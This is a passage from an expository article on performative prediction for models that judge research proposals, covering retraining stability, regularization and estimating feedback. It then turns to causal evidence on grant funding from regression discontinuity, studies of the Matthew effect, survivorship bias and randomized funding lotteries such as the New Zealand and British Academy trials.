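The performatively optimal forecast is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. That forecast keeps the field permanently crowded, so every project fails. A forecast of 0.49 would have a slightly higher error, 0.26, and every project would succeed.

### How far a stable judge can be from the best one

When the feedback is weak, a stable judge may be only slightly worse than an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. In the example with directions A and B, L is 1 if all forecasts stay between 0 and 1, so the bound is 0.2. The actual gap, between 1/4 and 1/3, is about 0.083.

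But Miller and colleagues point out that L can be so large that the bound is useless. In their counterexample, retraining settles on the worst model available. Their formula can describe a laboratory deciding how much computing time, θ, to commit to a direction. Committing θ costs θ²/2, and each unit returns *z*. The loss is cost minus return, so here it measures money rather than forecasting error. Suppose the return per unit grows with the commitment, *z* = 0.75θ, perhaps because the direction needs shared tools before it produces returns.

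At θ = 1, the laboratory earns 0.75, spends 0.5 and gains 0.25. Retraining treats the return of 0.75 per unit as a fixed property of the direction, which makes 0.75 the best commitment. When the laboratory cuts its commitment to 0.75, the return falls to about 0.56 per unit and the gain falls to 0.14. The next round recommends 0.56, and the commitment keeps shrinking toward zero, the only stable point. Zero is also the worst choice, because the gain is always θ²/4. The forgone gain grows without limit as the largest commitment the laboratory could have made increases.

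All three conditions of the convergence theorem hold here, with the sensitivity at 0.75, below the limit of 1. Retraining therefore converges in this example, so a laboratory can't take convergence as a sign that its judge is good. Miller and colleagues found that the danger in this example starts when the sensitivity reaches half the limit. They prove that performative risk is itself bowl-shaped below that point if the data that intermediate models produce meet a further condition. Small experiments can then lead to the optimum.

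### Slower retraining and longer memory

The simplest remedy for swings is to change the judge more slowly. Suppose a direction's success rate is 1 − 1.5θ, where θ is the forecast, because high forecasts cause crowding. The correct forecast is 0.4. Full retraining from 0.5 gives 0.25, 0.625, 0.063 and 0.906, in growing swings. If the laboratory instead moves its forecast halfway to the retrained value each time, it gets 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398.

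This works when the judge overshoots. It doesn't help when a higher forecast raises the outcome by more than the forecast rose, because the judge still moves in the wrong direction, only more slowly.

A laboratory can also retrain on all its past data, not just the latest batch. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, apply this to the cutoff example. Starting from a forecast of 1, the judge then forecasts 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. Although the forecasts settle, they keep alternating between the two sides of the cutoff, so the field doesn't settle and the projects still succeed one round and fail the next.

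Their general result covers any distribution map, including ones with jumps. The laboratory keeps all its past judges and picks one at random each time it needs a forecast. On average, no single judge would have had a much lower loss on the resulting data. The randomness is important because finding a single stable model under strong feedback is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems in that class.

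However, the guarantee improves slowly. For squared error on a single forecast between 0 and 1, the gap after T rounds is guaranteed to be at most (log T + 1)/T, which is about 0.52 after five rounds and 0.10 after fifty. The guarantee after five rounds is nearly useless, because always forecasting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25.

Averaging can also reduce the noise from small samples. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) recommends waiting for the model to stabilize and averaging only the later versions, because early ones depend too much on the starting point. This method again requires weak feedback.

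### Regularized retraining

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that regularization, which adds a penalty for large scores, can make retraining settle even when the judge's own influence is much larger than the quality of the work.

Suppose a project's average payoff is *s* + *bf*, where *f* is the judge's score, *b* is the feedback strength and *s* is the "stable signal", the part that doesn't depend on the judge. If the judge is trained with squared loss and a penalty of size δ, each round of retraining replaces *f* with (*s* + *bf*)/(1 + δ). The scores converge to *s*/(1 + δ − *b*) if *b* is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

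Suppose two proposals have stable signals of 1 and 0.5, and *b* is 2. Without a penalty, the first proposal's score starts at 0 and goes to 1, 3, 7 and 15, growing without limit. With a penalty of δ = 4, the scores settle at 1/3 and 1/6. These are too low as forecasts, but they put the proposals in the right order. If the judge starts by scoring the better proposal 0 and the worse one 1, the third retraining corrects the order.

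This result is encouraging for a laboratory that mainly needs a ranking, but it depends on two assumptions that could easily fail in research. One is that the feedback is equally strong for every project. Suppose A has a stable signal of 0.5 and a feedback strength of 0.6, while B has a stable signal of 0.8 and no feedback. Without a penalty, A settles at 1.25 and B at 0.8, so the weaker direction ranks higher. A penalty of 1 restores the correct order, with A at 0.36 and B at 0.40, but a laboratory would have to know how much the feedback differed between projects to choose that penalty.

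Whether A's lead is a mistake depends on the label. A may deserve its rank if support helps it produce more results, but not if support only brings it more citations.

The other assumption is that every kind of project keeps appearing in the data. The judge may make a kind of project rare but must not eliminate it, because retraining cannot recover the stable signal of a direction that the laboratory has stopped pursuing.

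### Learning the distribution map by experiment

None of these remedies is designed to find the optimum. To find it, a laboratory has to learn how the data respond to the judge. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method. The laboratory first deploys deliberately varied judges and estimates how the data shift with θ. It then uses that estimate to calculate which judge would have the lowest performative risk, without deploying any more.

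In the example with directions A and B, two judges would be enough to estimate the feedback strength. A succeeds 70% of the time under θ = 0 and 78% under θ = 0.4. Dividing the difference of 0.08 by 0.4 gives a feedback strength of 0.2, and the optimum of 1/3 follows by algebra. In a simulation of credit scoring, Miller and colleagues' method needed a few thousand samples, while a method that searched for the optimum by trial and error had not fully converged after a million.

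A few thousand samples are easy to generate in a simulation but hard to collect in real research. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 78% at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory would need about 470 projects in A under each judge. At eight projects a month, that would take almost ten years.

If the laboratory has already retrained twice, it can estimate the feedback strength with less work. Hardt shows how to calculate it from three consecutive judges, by dividing the second step by the first. In the same example, the judges were 0, 0.2 and 0.24, so the steps were 0.2 and 0.04, and their ratio is 0.2. This method is exact only with unlimited data, and the ratio is misleading if anything else changes between rounds, so the laboratory would first have to rule out other changes.

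Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an estimated map can also be wrong because it rests on too few samples or because the true response has a shape the laboratory never considered. If all the data come from one judge, they may not show the effect of its forecasts at all, because the judge always gave the same kinds of project the same scores.

### How well the theory fits research

The theory has rarely been tested on real deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that built a distribution map by deploying different models in the real world and recording the results. Most experiments add an invented response to an existing dataset. Several of the framework's assumptions also do not hold when it is applied to research, though extensions exist for some of them.

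#### The judge is a neural network

The convergence theorem requires a loss that is bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, which is not true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead requires the loss to be bowl-shaped in the model's predictions. Squared error meets this condition even when it isn't bowl-shaped in the parameters. The paper also assumes that the data respond to the model's predictions, which suits research because a laboratory reacts to the judge's scores and not to its parameters.

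In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how the data can shift. Their measure of distance becomes infinite if one judge produces a kind of project that another eliminates, so this theorem doesn't cover a judge that eliminates B either. Retraining must also find the best fit in every round, which training a large network doesn't guarantee.

Cutoffs are a further problem because a small change in scores can cause a large change in the data. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin schools, where the chance of graduating jumps at the risk score that triggers extra help. A laboratory that funds its ten highest-scoring proposals also has a cutoff. With thousands of proposals, a small change in scores moves only a few across the cutoff and the data may still shift gradually, but with a dozen large projects, replacing one with another can change most of the data.

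#### A field remembers earlier judges

In the original framework, deploying the same judge twice must produce the same data. In research, past work affects later data, because people trained in A stay in A and the tools they built remain available. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a "stateful" version of the theory, introduced by Brown and colleagues in 2022, in which the next data depend on both the current model and the current data. A stable state is then a pair of a model and a distribution in which neither changes the other. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses this version to study retraining on finite samples, and Farina and Perdomo extend their result on random mixtures to the stateful version.

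If the field has memory, so that it responds to a new judge only gradually, an early measurement will underestimate the feedback. Suppose each year 80% of the field carries on as before and 20% responds to the new judge. After a year under the judge with θ = 0.4, A's success rate would have risen from 70% to only 71.6%, and a laboratory that measured the feedback then would get 0.04 instead of 0.2. After five years, the field would have made about two thirds of the full change.

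This model assumes that the effects of the past fade, but some are permanent. Once somebody has proved a theorem, proving it again brings no new credit, so a research direction can't return to its earlier state even if the laboratory brings back its earlier judge. The usual stateful models therefore fit attention and staffing better than discoveries.

#### Outcomes take years

The number of retraining rounds matters much more when each round takes a year. With a feedback strength of 0.2, two rounds remove 96% of the initial error. But Hardt also considers an outcome determined 90% by the judge's influence and 10% by quality. In that case, each round without regularization removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it would take 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial error.

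Regularization would cut this to about two rounds, but it would also shrink the differences between the scores by a factor of 19. Sampling noise would shrink by less, so a laboratory with few outcomes may not be able to tell good proposals from bad ones.

Another option is to update the model less often, using more data each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that collecting more data between deployments reduces the number of deployments needed but requires more samples overall. They note that this works better when the feedback is strong, while frequent updates suit weak feedback. Neither schedule makes citations arrive sooner. When a population adapts slowly and the only data come from real deployments, finding a good model may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

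Over such a period, the distribution map is likely to change. Hardt proves that the result of retraining can still stop depending on where it started if the feedback stays weak enough or the penalty large enough. But if the stable signal keeps changing, retraining may have no fixed judge to settle on.

#### Several laboratories retrain at once

The theory also extends to several model builders whose choices affect each other's data. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) builds on a result that simultaneous retraining converges to a unique joint equilibrium if the combined feedback is weak enough, which for one builder means ε < γ/β. Farina and Perdomo's method again requires no limit on the feedback, but its equilibrium is a joint random mixture over all the laboratories' judges.

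Feedback can be weak for each laboratory but strong for the field as a whole. Suppose two laboratories publish forecasts *p* and *q* for the same direction, and its success rate is 1 − 0.75(*p* + *q*). If only one of them retrains, its forecasts settle. If both start with the same forecast and retrain together, the success rate becomes 1 − 1.5*p*, the same formula that produced growing swings when a single laboratory retrained fully. Each laboratory could therefore test its own judge while the other isn't retraining and measure a feedback strength below 1 in size, even though their forecasts would swing more and more widely if both retrained.

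## Separating a project's promise from the effect of funding it

A research judge's choices feed back into its records largely to the extent that funding makes projects more likely to succeed. Ordinary records don't show the size of this effect. Funded projects usually do better than unfunded ones, but that may be because reviewers picked promising work, because the money helped, or both.

Suppose the laboratory gives extra computing time to the projects its judge favors, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 30% of the rest. If 60% of the favored projects would have succeeded without the extra time, the judge picked well and the extra time was wasted. If only 30% would have succeeded without it, the favored projects were no more promising than the rest, and the extra time produced the whole gap. If 45% would have, promise and extra time each account for half of the gap.

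Let Y(1) be a project's outcome with support and Y(0) its outcome without. The gap in the records is the sum of two quantities:

- the effect of support, which is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among supported projects
- the difference in promise, which is the average Y(0) of supported projects minus the average Y(0) of the rest

Nobody observes Y(0), the outcome without support, for a supported project, so the records give only the sum of Y(0) and the effect of support. Telling the judge which projects had support doesn't separate the two if whoever chose those projects knew something that the records omit.

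A laboratory needs to know both how promising a project is and how much extra computing time would improve its chance of success, because the most promising project isn't always the best use of that time. Suppose extra time raises one project's chance of success from 70% to 75% and another's from 20% to 50%. The first project is more promising, but the second gains six times as much from the extra time.

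### Comparing applicants around a cutoff

Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of an award by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. Suppose a panel scores proposals out of 100 and funds those that score at least 80. A proposal with 80 points is hardly more promising than one with 79, and a different reviewer might have reversed their order, but only the one with 80 gets the money. If later outcomes rise gradually with the score and then jump at 80, the jump is the effect of the award.

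Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, state this formally. For an outcome Y, a score X and a cutoff *c*:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = *c*] = lim(*x*↓*c*) E[Y | X = *x*] − lim(*x*↑*c*) E[Y | X = *x*]

The right side is the average outcome as scores approach the cutoff from above, minus the average as they approach it from below. Both averages are observable. The left side is the effect of the award for applicants at the cutoff, so the method gives no estimate for an applicant who scored 95 or 40.

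Panels often make exceptions, funding a few proposals below the funding line and rejecting a few above it. Researchers then use a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity design, which divides the jump in the outcome at the line by the jump in the chance of an award. If crossing the line raises that chance from 20% to 80% and adds three papers on average, an award adds 3/0.6, or five papers.

The method assumes that applicants can't control their scores precisely and that nothing else changes at the cutoff. Researchers check whether applicants bunch just above the cutoff and whether those on either side differed before the award. The assumption is usually reasonable with human reviewers but riskier with a research judge, especially if the laboratory trains an idea generator against it, as Tong and colleagues did. The generator could revise a proposal until it just cleared the cutoff, and proposals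 on either side would then differ in how much work had gone into raising their scores.

Rejected grant applicants usually continue their research, so their outcomes are available for comparison. To make the same comparison, a laboratory would have to give basic support to its own rejected projects, or at least to those just below the cutoff. It would then be measuring the effect of extra support rather than the effect of supporting a project at all.

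### Early awards and later funding

Later funding is an unreliable label for whether a project succeeded, because a second grant may reflect the Matthew effect rather than the results of the first. The Matthew effect, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1968, is the tendency of past success to bring further success even to people who are no more able than their rivals.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) measured the effect of funding by comparing the lowest-ranked winners of an early-career grant with the highest-ranked losers in a Dutch program with a strict cutoff. Of these narrow winners, 26% later won a midcareer grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Over eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding as the losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. Neighboring applicants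 elsewhere in the ranking didn't differ in this way, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap at the cutoff.

Part of the gap arose because fewer losers applied again. Only 40% of them tried for a midcareer grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Of those who applied, about 25% of losers and 44% of winners succeeded. If the losers had applied at the winners' rate and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. On this calculation, the difference in application rates explains about 5 points of the 16-point gap. It explains about 8 points if the calculation uses the winners' success rate instead.

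Better research doesn't seem to explain the rest, since Bol and colleagues found no jump in papers or citations at the cutoff. The first award may have impressed later reviewers, or it may have given the winners time to write better proposals. In either case, a judge trained on later funding would partly learn who had won before.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis and found a much smaller effect. It used 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Overall, 26% of funded early-career applicants won funding again later, compared with 15% of unfunded applicants who later won funding. Most of the programs have no strict cutoff, so Traag and colleagues estimated the threshold and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. Among these applicants,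 20% of the funded and 18% of the unfunded later won funding.

They estimate that the award caused about 3 of the 11 points. (The percentages near the cutoff differ by only 2, presumably because of rounding.) Their reported *p* of 0.087 is the probability, under their statistical model, that the award had no positive effect, rather than a conventional p-value. A rough calculation from the sample of 1,699 applicants puts the effect between −1 and 6 points.

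The pooled figure also averages over large differences between funders. Near the cutoff, 46% of funded applicants in Luxembourg won later funding, compared with 14% of unfunded ones. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, 38% of funded applicants did, compared with 50% of unfunded ones, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Traag and colleagues suggest that Luxembourg's funder encourages follow-up applications, while the Canadian one offers bridge grants to strong applicants who narrowly lose.

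Traag and colleagues fitted a model to study applicants further from the cutoff. In the model, a hidden variable, quality, influences review scores, citations and the decision to apply again. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after an award and 29% without one. This result held for all but one of the funders they analyzed separately. Previous awards didn't reliably raise review scores. Traag and colleagues therefore attribute the Matthew effect mainly to who applies, whereas Bol and colleagues also found that previous winners had more success when they applied.

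### What a judge would learn from the raw gap

A research judge that learned from the pooled records would be wrong to treat the whole 11-point gap as promise, because roughly a quarter of it is the effect of the award. Subtracting 3 points from the funded group's 26% gives a crude correction, leaving 23% against 15% for the unfunded group. This assumes that the award helps a typical winner as much as it helps one near the cutoff.

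The judge could make a larger mistake about applicants who were nearly equal before the award. Suppose one narrowly won an early award and another narrowly lost. A judge given only the award results would predict later funding for 26% of applicants like the first and 15% of those like the second, when the right figures are about 20% and 18%. It would misjudge the effect of the award and also apply the average difference in promise between winners and losers to two people who hardly differ. Keeping the original review scores would reduce the second error because they would show how close the decision was.

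If the judge then favored previous winners, the next records would contain more awards to them and fewer applications from previous losers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes this as a feedback loop that exaggerates real differences between researchers.

### Effects on research output

An award can bring in more money without producing more research. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of British early-career awards with 406 unsuccessful applicants, weighting the two groups to match on recorded characteristics such as age, past income and citations. The winners later received more research income, but overall they published no more papers and gained no more citations. Among women alone, the winners did gain more citations. The main advantage of using a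 cutoff is that it can also account for unrecorded differences between the groups, which this weighting can't.

Studies that do use a cutoff have found effects on output ranging from none to very large. *Research Grants and Independent Scientific Contributions* (Bajgar and Karapetyan, 2025) examines Czech medical grants, and *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) examines grants from the Research Council of Norway. The table compares their results with Ghirelli and colleagues' findings on the European Research Council (ERC) and with two earlier studies, as described by Ghirelli and colleagues and by Adda and colleagues. Of these earlier studies, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) covers the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Ganguli (2017) covers emergency grants to scientists in the former Soviet Union.

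| Grants | Estimated effect of an award | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ERC, studied by Ghirelli and colleagues | No significant overall effect | Up to nine years |
| NIH, studied by Jacob and Lefgren | About one extra paper | Five years |
| Czech medical research, studied by Bajgar and Karapetyan | About two extra papers (17%) | Five years |
| Norway, studied by Adda and colleagues | About five extra articles (57%) | Years two to four after applying |
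| Former Soviet Union, studied by Ganguli | About two extra papers, more than doubling output | Three years |

Much of the variation probably depends on how much funding unsuccessful applicants find elsewhere. These studies measure the difference between winning and losing a particular grant, which isn't the same as the difference between having money and having none. Suppose a grant adds five papers compared with no money, but unsuccessful applicants replace 80% of the money from other sources. If output rises in proportion to funding, the measured effect will be one paper.

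Rejected ERC applicants seem to find other support. Ghirelli and colleagues found that winners' later papers acknowledged more European Union funds, but the total number of funds was similar for both groups. These figures are counts of funds, not amounts of money, and they include funds held by coauthors. Researchers in Norway have few alternatives to the Research Council, and Soviet scientists had almost no other support when the emergency grants arrived.

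Losers can also catch up by applying to the same funder again. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won or lost an R01, the NIH's standard research grant. An R01 was worth $1.3 million over five years on average, but losers who remained in the NIH system trailed the winners by only $0.29 million in NIH funding over that period, so many of them presumably won an NIH grant on a later attempt. The study found no sign that other funders made up the difference. The two groups published similar numbers of papers.

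Replacement funding can't explain every difference in the table, because grants also vary in size and research costs more in some fields than in others. The measured effect also depends on which outcome is counted. In the Czech study, grants added about 1.8 papers on which the grant holder was first or last author, which usually indicates a major contribution. That was a 40% increase, compared with 17% for all papers. A judge trained on total papers would not capture this larger proportional effect on the work that grant holders led.

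Ghirelli and colleagues found that ERC grant winners near the cutoff had no overall advantage in output, even though one of the study's choices should have made the grants look better than they were. The study removed 720 rejected applications from people who won an ERC grant at another attempt, which probably took some of the strongest researchers out of the comparison group.

These results also show why a laboratory can't assume that a quarter of every raw gap comes from support. In Norway, funded applicants published about 12.1 articles and unfunded ones 9.1, a gap of three. The estimated effect of a grant is about five articles, which is more than the whole gap. Taken literally, this would mean that without grants, the funded researchers would have published less than the unfunded ones. More likely, grants helped applicants near the cutoff more than the average winner, or the estimate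 is imprecise. Adda and colleagues had to infer the cutoffs because they lacked complete records of which panel judged each application.

A laboratory that controls all the computing time is more like Norway or the former Soviet Union than like the ERC, because a project it rejects has no other source of support. The effect of support could therefore be large, and so could the judge's error if it mistook that effect for the project's promise.

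### Who remains in the records

Even a careful comparison around a cutoff can go wrong if it leaves out people who later gave up. Wang, Jones and Wang compared 561 narrow winners with 623 narrow losers and found that, in the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang, Jones and Wang concluded that an early setback appears to improve the performance of those who persevere.

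Wang, Jones and Wang's figures cover only scientists who later applied for or received NIH grants. Narrowly missing a grant raised the chance of leaving the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker losers were more likely to leave, those who remained would look better even if they had learned nothing from failing. To test this, the researchers removed winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained, and the losers still outperformed the winners.

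Traag and colleagues use a simulation to argue that this test doesn't fully correct the bias. In a simplified version, 100 winners and 100 losers have the same range of citation rates, and the award has no effect on citations. The ten most cited losers apply again, along with 20 winners chosen at random. On average, these losers are at about the 95th percentile for citations and these winners are at about the 50th. Removing the ten least cited of these 20 winners makes the application rates equal, but it raises the average for the remaining winners only to about the 75th percentile. The losers who reapply still look better than the winners, even though losing didn't affect their citations.

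Traag and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Among applicants near the cutoff who applied again, the papers losers published between the two applications had an average field-adjusted citation rate of 6.35, compared with 3.90 for winners. The difference disappeared when Traag and colleagues also included applicants near the cutoff who did not apply again. In a public review of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a reviewer wrote that the setback effect seems to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

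This doesn't settle what happened at the NIH, which wasn't among the six funders. Wang, Jones and Wang also found that the winners and losers who stayed had been similar before the award. But people may have decided whether to stay based on how their work went afterward, which earlier records can't show. Regression discontinuity doesn't solve this problem if the analysis includes only those who stayed. The cutoff makes the two groups comparable when the panel decides, but they may no longer be comparable once some people leave. The selection explanation seems more convincing than the idea that rejection improves scientists.

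A judge trained only on finished projects could make the same mistake. Suppose the laboratory supports 100 projects, all of which finish, and 50 succeed. It rejects another 100, but the 20 with the best early results still finish on spare computing time, and 14 of those succeed. Among finished projects, 70% of the rejected ones and 50% of the supported ones succeed, so the judge may learn to favor whatever the rejected projects have in common. Among all 200 projects, the success rate is 14% for rejected projects and 50% for supported ones. The laboratory can avoid this error by listing every project when it allocates support and recording an outcome for each, including those that stop.

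People can disappear from the records too. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university payments to earnings and tax records to study staff in laboratories with a single R01 grant. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days, these staff became 3 percentage points, or 40%, more likely not to be working in the United States. A study that followed only people still working in American research would miss some of the damage.

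### When a whole direction gains or loses support

A regression discontinuity shows what changes when one applicant near the cutoff is funded instead of rejected, while the rest of the field stays the same. Moving half of a laboratory's computing time from direction B to direction A is a much larger change, and its effects could be very different.

Projects far from the cutoff may respond differently to funding. Ghirelli and colleagues also compared how the output of ERC winners and losers changed over time, which includes winners well above the cutoff. They found that grants increased output in several fields, including chemistry and medicine, and that the top-ranked applicants seemed to account for the gains. The comparison is valid only if both groups' output would have followed the same trend without the grants. The trends before the award mostly support this, but the top-ranked applicants'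 output may have been about to grow faster anyway.

Some of the benefit to winners may also come at the expense of losers. If two similar applicants later compete for one grant, an early award may help the winner get it. Giving both applicants early awards wouldn't create a second grant. The gap in later funding at the cutoff could therefore be large even if early awards didn't increase the total.

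Projects in the same direction affect one another in other ways. Suppose a project's success rate is 20%, plus 5 points if it has support. Shared tools add up to 40 points more, depending on what fraction of the direction's projects have support. A comparison at the cutoff would show a gain of only 5 points, because projects on both sides use the same tools. But supporting every project in the direction instead of none would raise the success rate from 20% to 65%. If, instead of shared tools adding points, crowding subtracted up to 15, the comparison would still show a gain of 5 points, but supporting the whole direction would lower its success rate from 20% to 10%.

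Comparing research areas gets closer to what the laboratory needs to know, because the estimates can include effects that spread between projects in the same area. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used quirks in the NIH's peer review rules that gave some areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise, and found that NIH funding led to more patents by drug and biotechnology firms. However, these funding differences are probably much smaller than the change when a laboratory abandons a direction.

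Awarding grants by lottery, as in a randomized trial in New Zealand, can extend the comparison to applicants who are not near the cutoff. But if the lottery is among individual projects, the winners and losers still share tools and face the same crowding. To measure the effects of shared tools and crowding, a laboratory would have to vary its support for whole research directions.

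## Using random allocation to learn which research pays off

A lottery removes the need to guess at hidden quality because chance decides which eligible projects receive support. The winners may still happen to be more promising than the losers, but such differences shrink as the number of projects grows. The difference between the two groups' later outcomes therefore estimates the effect of support. Unlike an estimate from a funding cutoff, it applies to every proposal in the draw, not just those near the cutoff.

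The same lottery can also test how well the research judge's scores predict outcomes, which is a separate question from whether funding makes researchers more productive. *Does peer review choose the best science?* makes this distinction for the NIH. Reviewers might be bad at picking the best applications, yet a grant could still make its holder more productive by paying for a laboratory and students. A funder can measure the effect of funding by comparing lottery winners with losers, and can test the judge by comparing its scores with the winners' outcomes.

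The two comparisons can give very different answers. Suppose a laboratory enters 200 projects in a lottery, gives extra computing time to 100 of them, and gets these success rates:

| | Winners | Losers | Effect of extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with higher scores | 42% | 34% | 8 points |
| Projects with lower scores | 38% | 16% | 22 points |
| All projects | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

Extra time helps projects succeed. The scores predict which projects succeed without it, but they hardly predict which succeed among those randomly given it. Lower-scoring projects therefore gain more from extra time, and a laboratory that gave it to its highest-scoring projects would waste much of it.

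Most studies of review scores can't make this comparison because they have outcomes only for funded work, as Wang (2026) explains in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. One such study covered 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. If you took one grant that had led to a highly cited paper and one that had not, the first had the better score only 52% of the time. But the proposals with the worst scores rarely received money, so the study couldn't show whether they would have done worse.

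### How funders run lotteries

Funders that use lotteries usually combine them with review, a practice called partial randomization. In the most common design, reviewers reject proposals below a quality threshold and the funder draws winners from the rest with equal odds. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the users.

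The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a lottery only for close calls. It estimates a range for each proposal's quality, funds proposals whose whole range is above the funding line and rejects those whose whole range is below it. The rest enter the lottery. There is a good case for treating these proposals as ties. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded if different reviewers had scored them. But a lottery limited to ties provides evidence only about borderline proposals.

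A lottery could also come before the ranking. The Research on Research Institute's *'Lottery First' methods* describes a session for funders on replacing part of the usual ranking with random selection. A funder that chose proposals at random before any screening could learn whether reviewers were right about the ones they normally reject, though it would have to fund some weak proposals.

#### Passing over a better proposal

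Goldberg and colleagues object that a threshold lottery can reject a proposal and fund one that is clearly worse. They represent each proposal's quality as an interval, such as the range from its lowest to its highest review score. Suppose a funder can support one of three proposals, with intervals of 6 to 9 for A, 5 to 8 for B and 2 to 4 for C. It's unclear whether A or B is better, but every reviewer of C gave a lower score than any reviewer of A or B. If all three pass the threshold, C still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

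Their alternative, MERIT, sets the odds of funding each proposal to maximize the expected number of truly top proposals selected under the least favorable ranking that fits the intervals. Here, A and B each get a 50% chance and C gets none. If the funder always chose A, it would miss the best proposal whenever that was B, while an even split selects the best one half the time in either case.

MERIT also guarantees that no proposal wins while a clearly better one loses. This suits a funder that only wants to choose well, but it is less suitable for checking the reviewers, because if C can never win, nobody will find out whether they were wrong about it.

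Goldberg and colleagues also prove that a funder with a complete probability model of scores and quality doesn't need to randomize, because some fixed choice does at least as well on average. But a laboratory using a research judge needs to check that model, and a random draw gives a fair comparison even if the judge's probabilities are wrong.

#### Unequal odds

Lotteries with sharp boundaries also react too strongly to small changes in scores. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) found, using real reviews from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss funder, that changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

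They propose a Clipped Linear Lottery, in which the chance of selection rises steadily with estimated quality:

*p* = *wu* + *b*

Here *u* is the estimated quality, *w* sets how steeply the chance of funding rises with quality, and the funder adjusts *b* until the chances add up to the number of grants. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. In an example with two grants and four candidates, *w* is 2 and *b* is −0.6. The weakest candidate then has a 0% chance, a proposal with a quality of 0.4 has a 20% chance, one with 0.7 has an 80% chance, and the strongest has a 100% chance.

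Unequal odds don't bias the evidence if the laboratory records them and weights each funded project by 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that project had of being funded. A funded project that had a 20% chance counts five times, since it stands for itself and four similar projects that missed out. A project with outcome *Y* has probability *p* of entering the records, where it counts as *Y*/*p*. Its expected contribution is therefore *p* × *Y*/*p* = *Y*, the same as if the laboratory had funded everything. No weight can make up for a project with no chance of being funded, so a laboratory that uses this method should give every project at least a small chance.

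### The New Zealand trial

A funding lottery in New Zealand has served as a randomized trial. In 2013, the Health Research Council began awarding some of its grants at random among applicants shortlisted by reviewers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. They report rate ratios, which are the winners' rate of publications or citations divided by the losers' rate, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

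| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

Both ratios are close to 1, but this doesn't show that funding had no effect. If unfunded researchers published ten papers over some period, the best estimate for funded ones would be 9.5, with an interval from 6.7 to 13.9, so the trial is compatible with either a substantial loss or a substantial gain. The 17% increase that Bajgar and Karapetyan found for Czech medical grants is well inside the interval, but the 57% increase in Norway, where the grants were different, is outside it.

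In a statement from HERC, a health economics research center at Oxford, Philip Clarke, one of the study's researchers, calls the results inconclusive and the study an important proof of concept. Judging by the width of the interval, a trial would need roughly 970 researchers, eleven times as many as in this study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 17% increase in publications.

### A larger trial in Britain

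The British Academy's Small Research Grants could come closer to that number. Since 2022, the Academy has chosen winners by lot from the applications that pass a quality threshold, which about 60% do, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. If the usual share passed, the draw included over 700 applications, about eight times the number of researchers in the New Zealand trial. But the grants are worth at most £10,000, so their effect may be too small to detect even with several rounds of data.

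The results will also take time. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because its grants last up to two years and a three-year trial was too short to collect the outcomes.

The number of applications rose by about 70% after the British Academy's lottery began. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* that the increase was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian applicants. Comparing awards from before and after 2022 would therefore mix the effect of the lottery with a change in who applied. Comparing lottery winners and losers from the same round avoids this problem.

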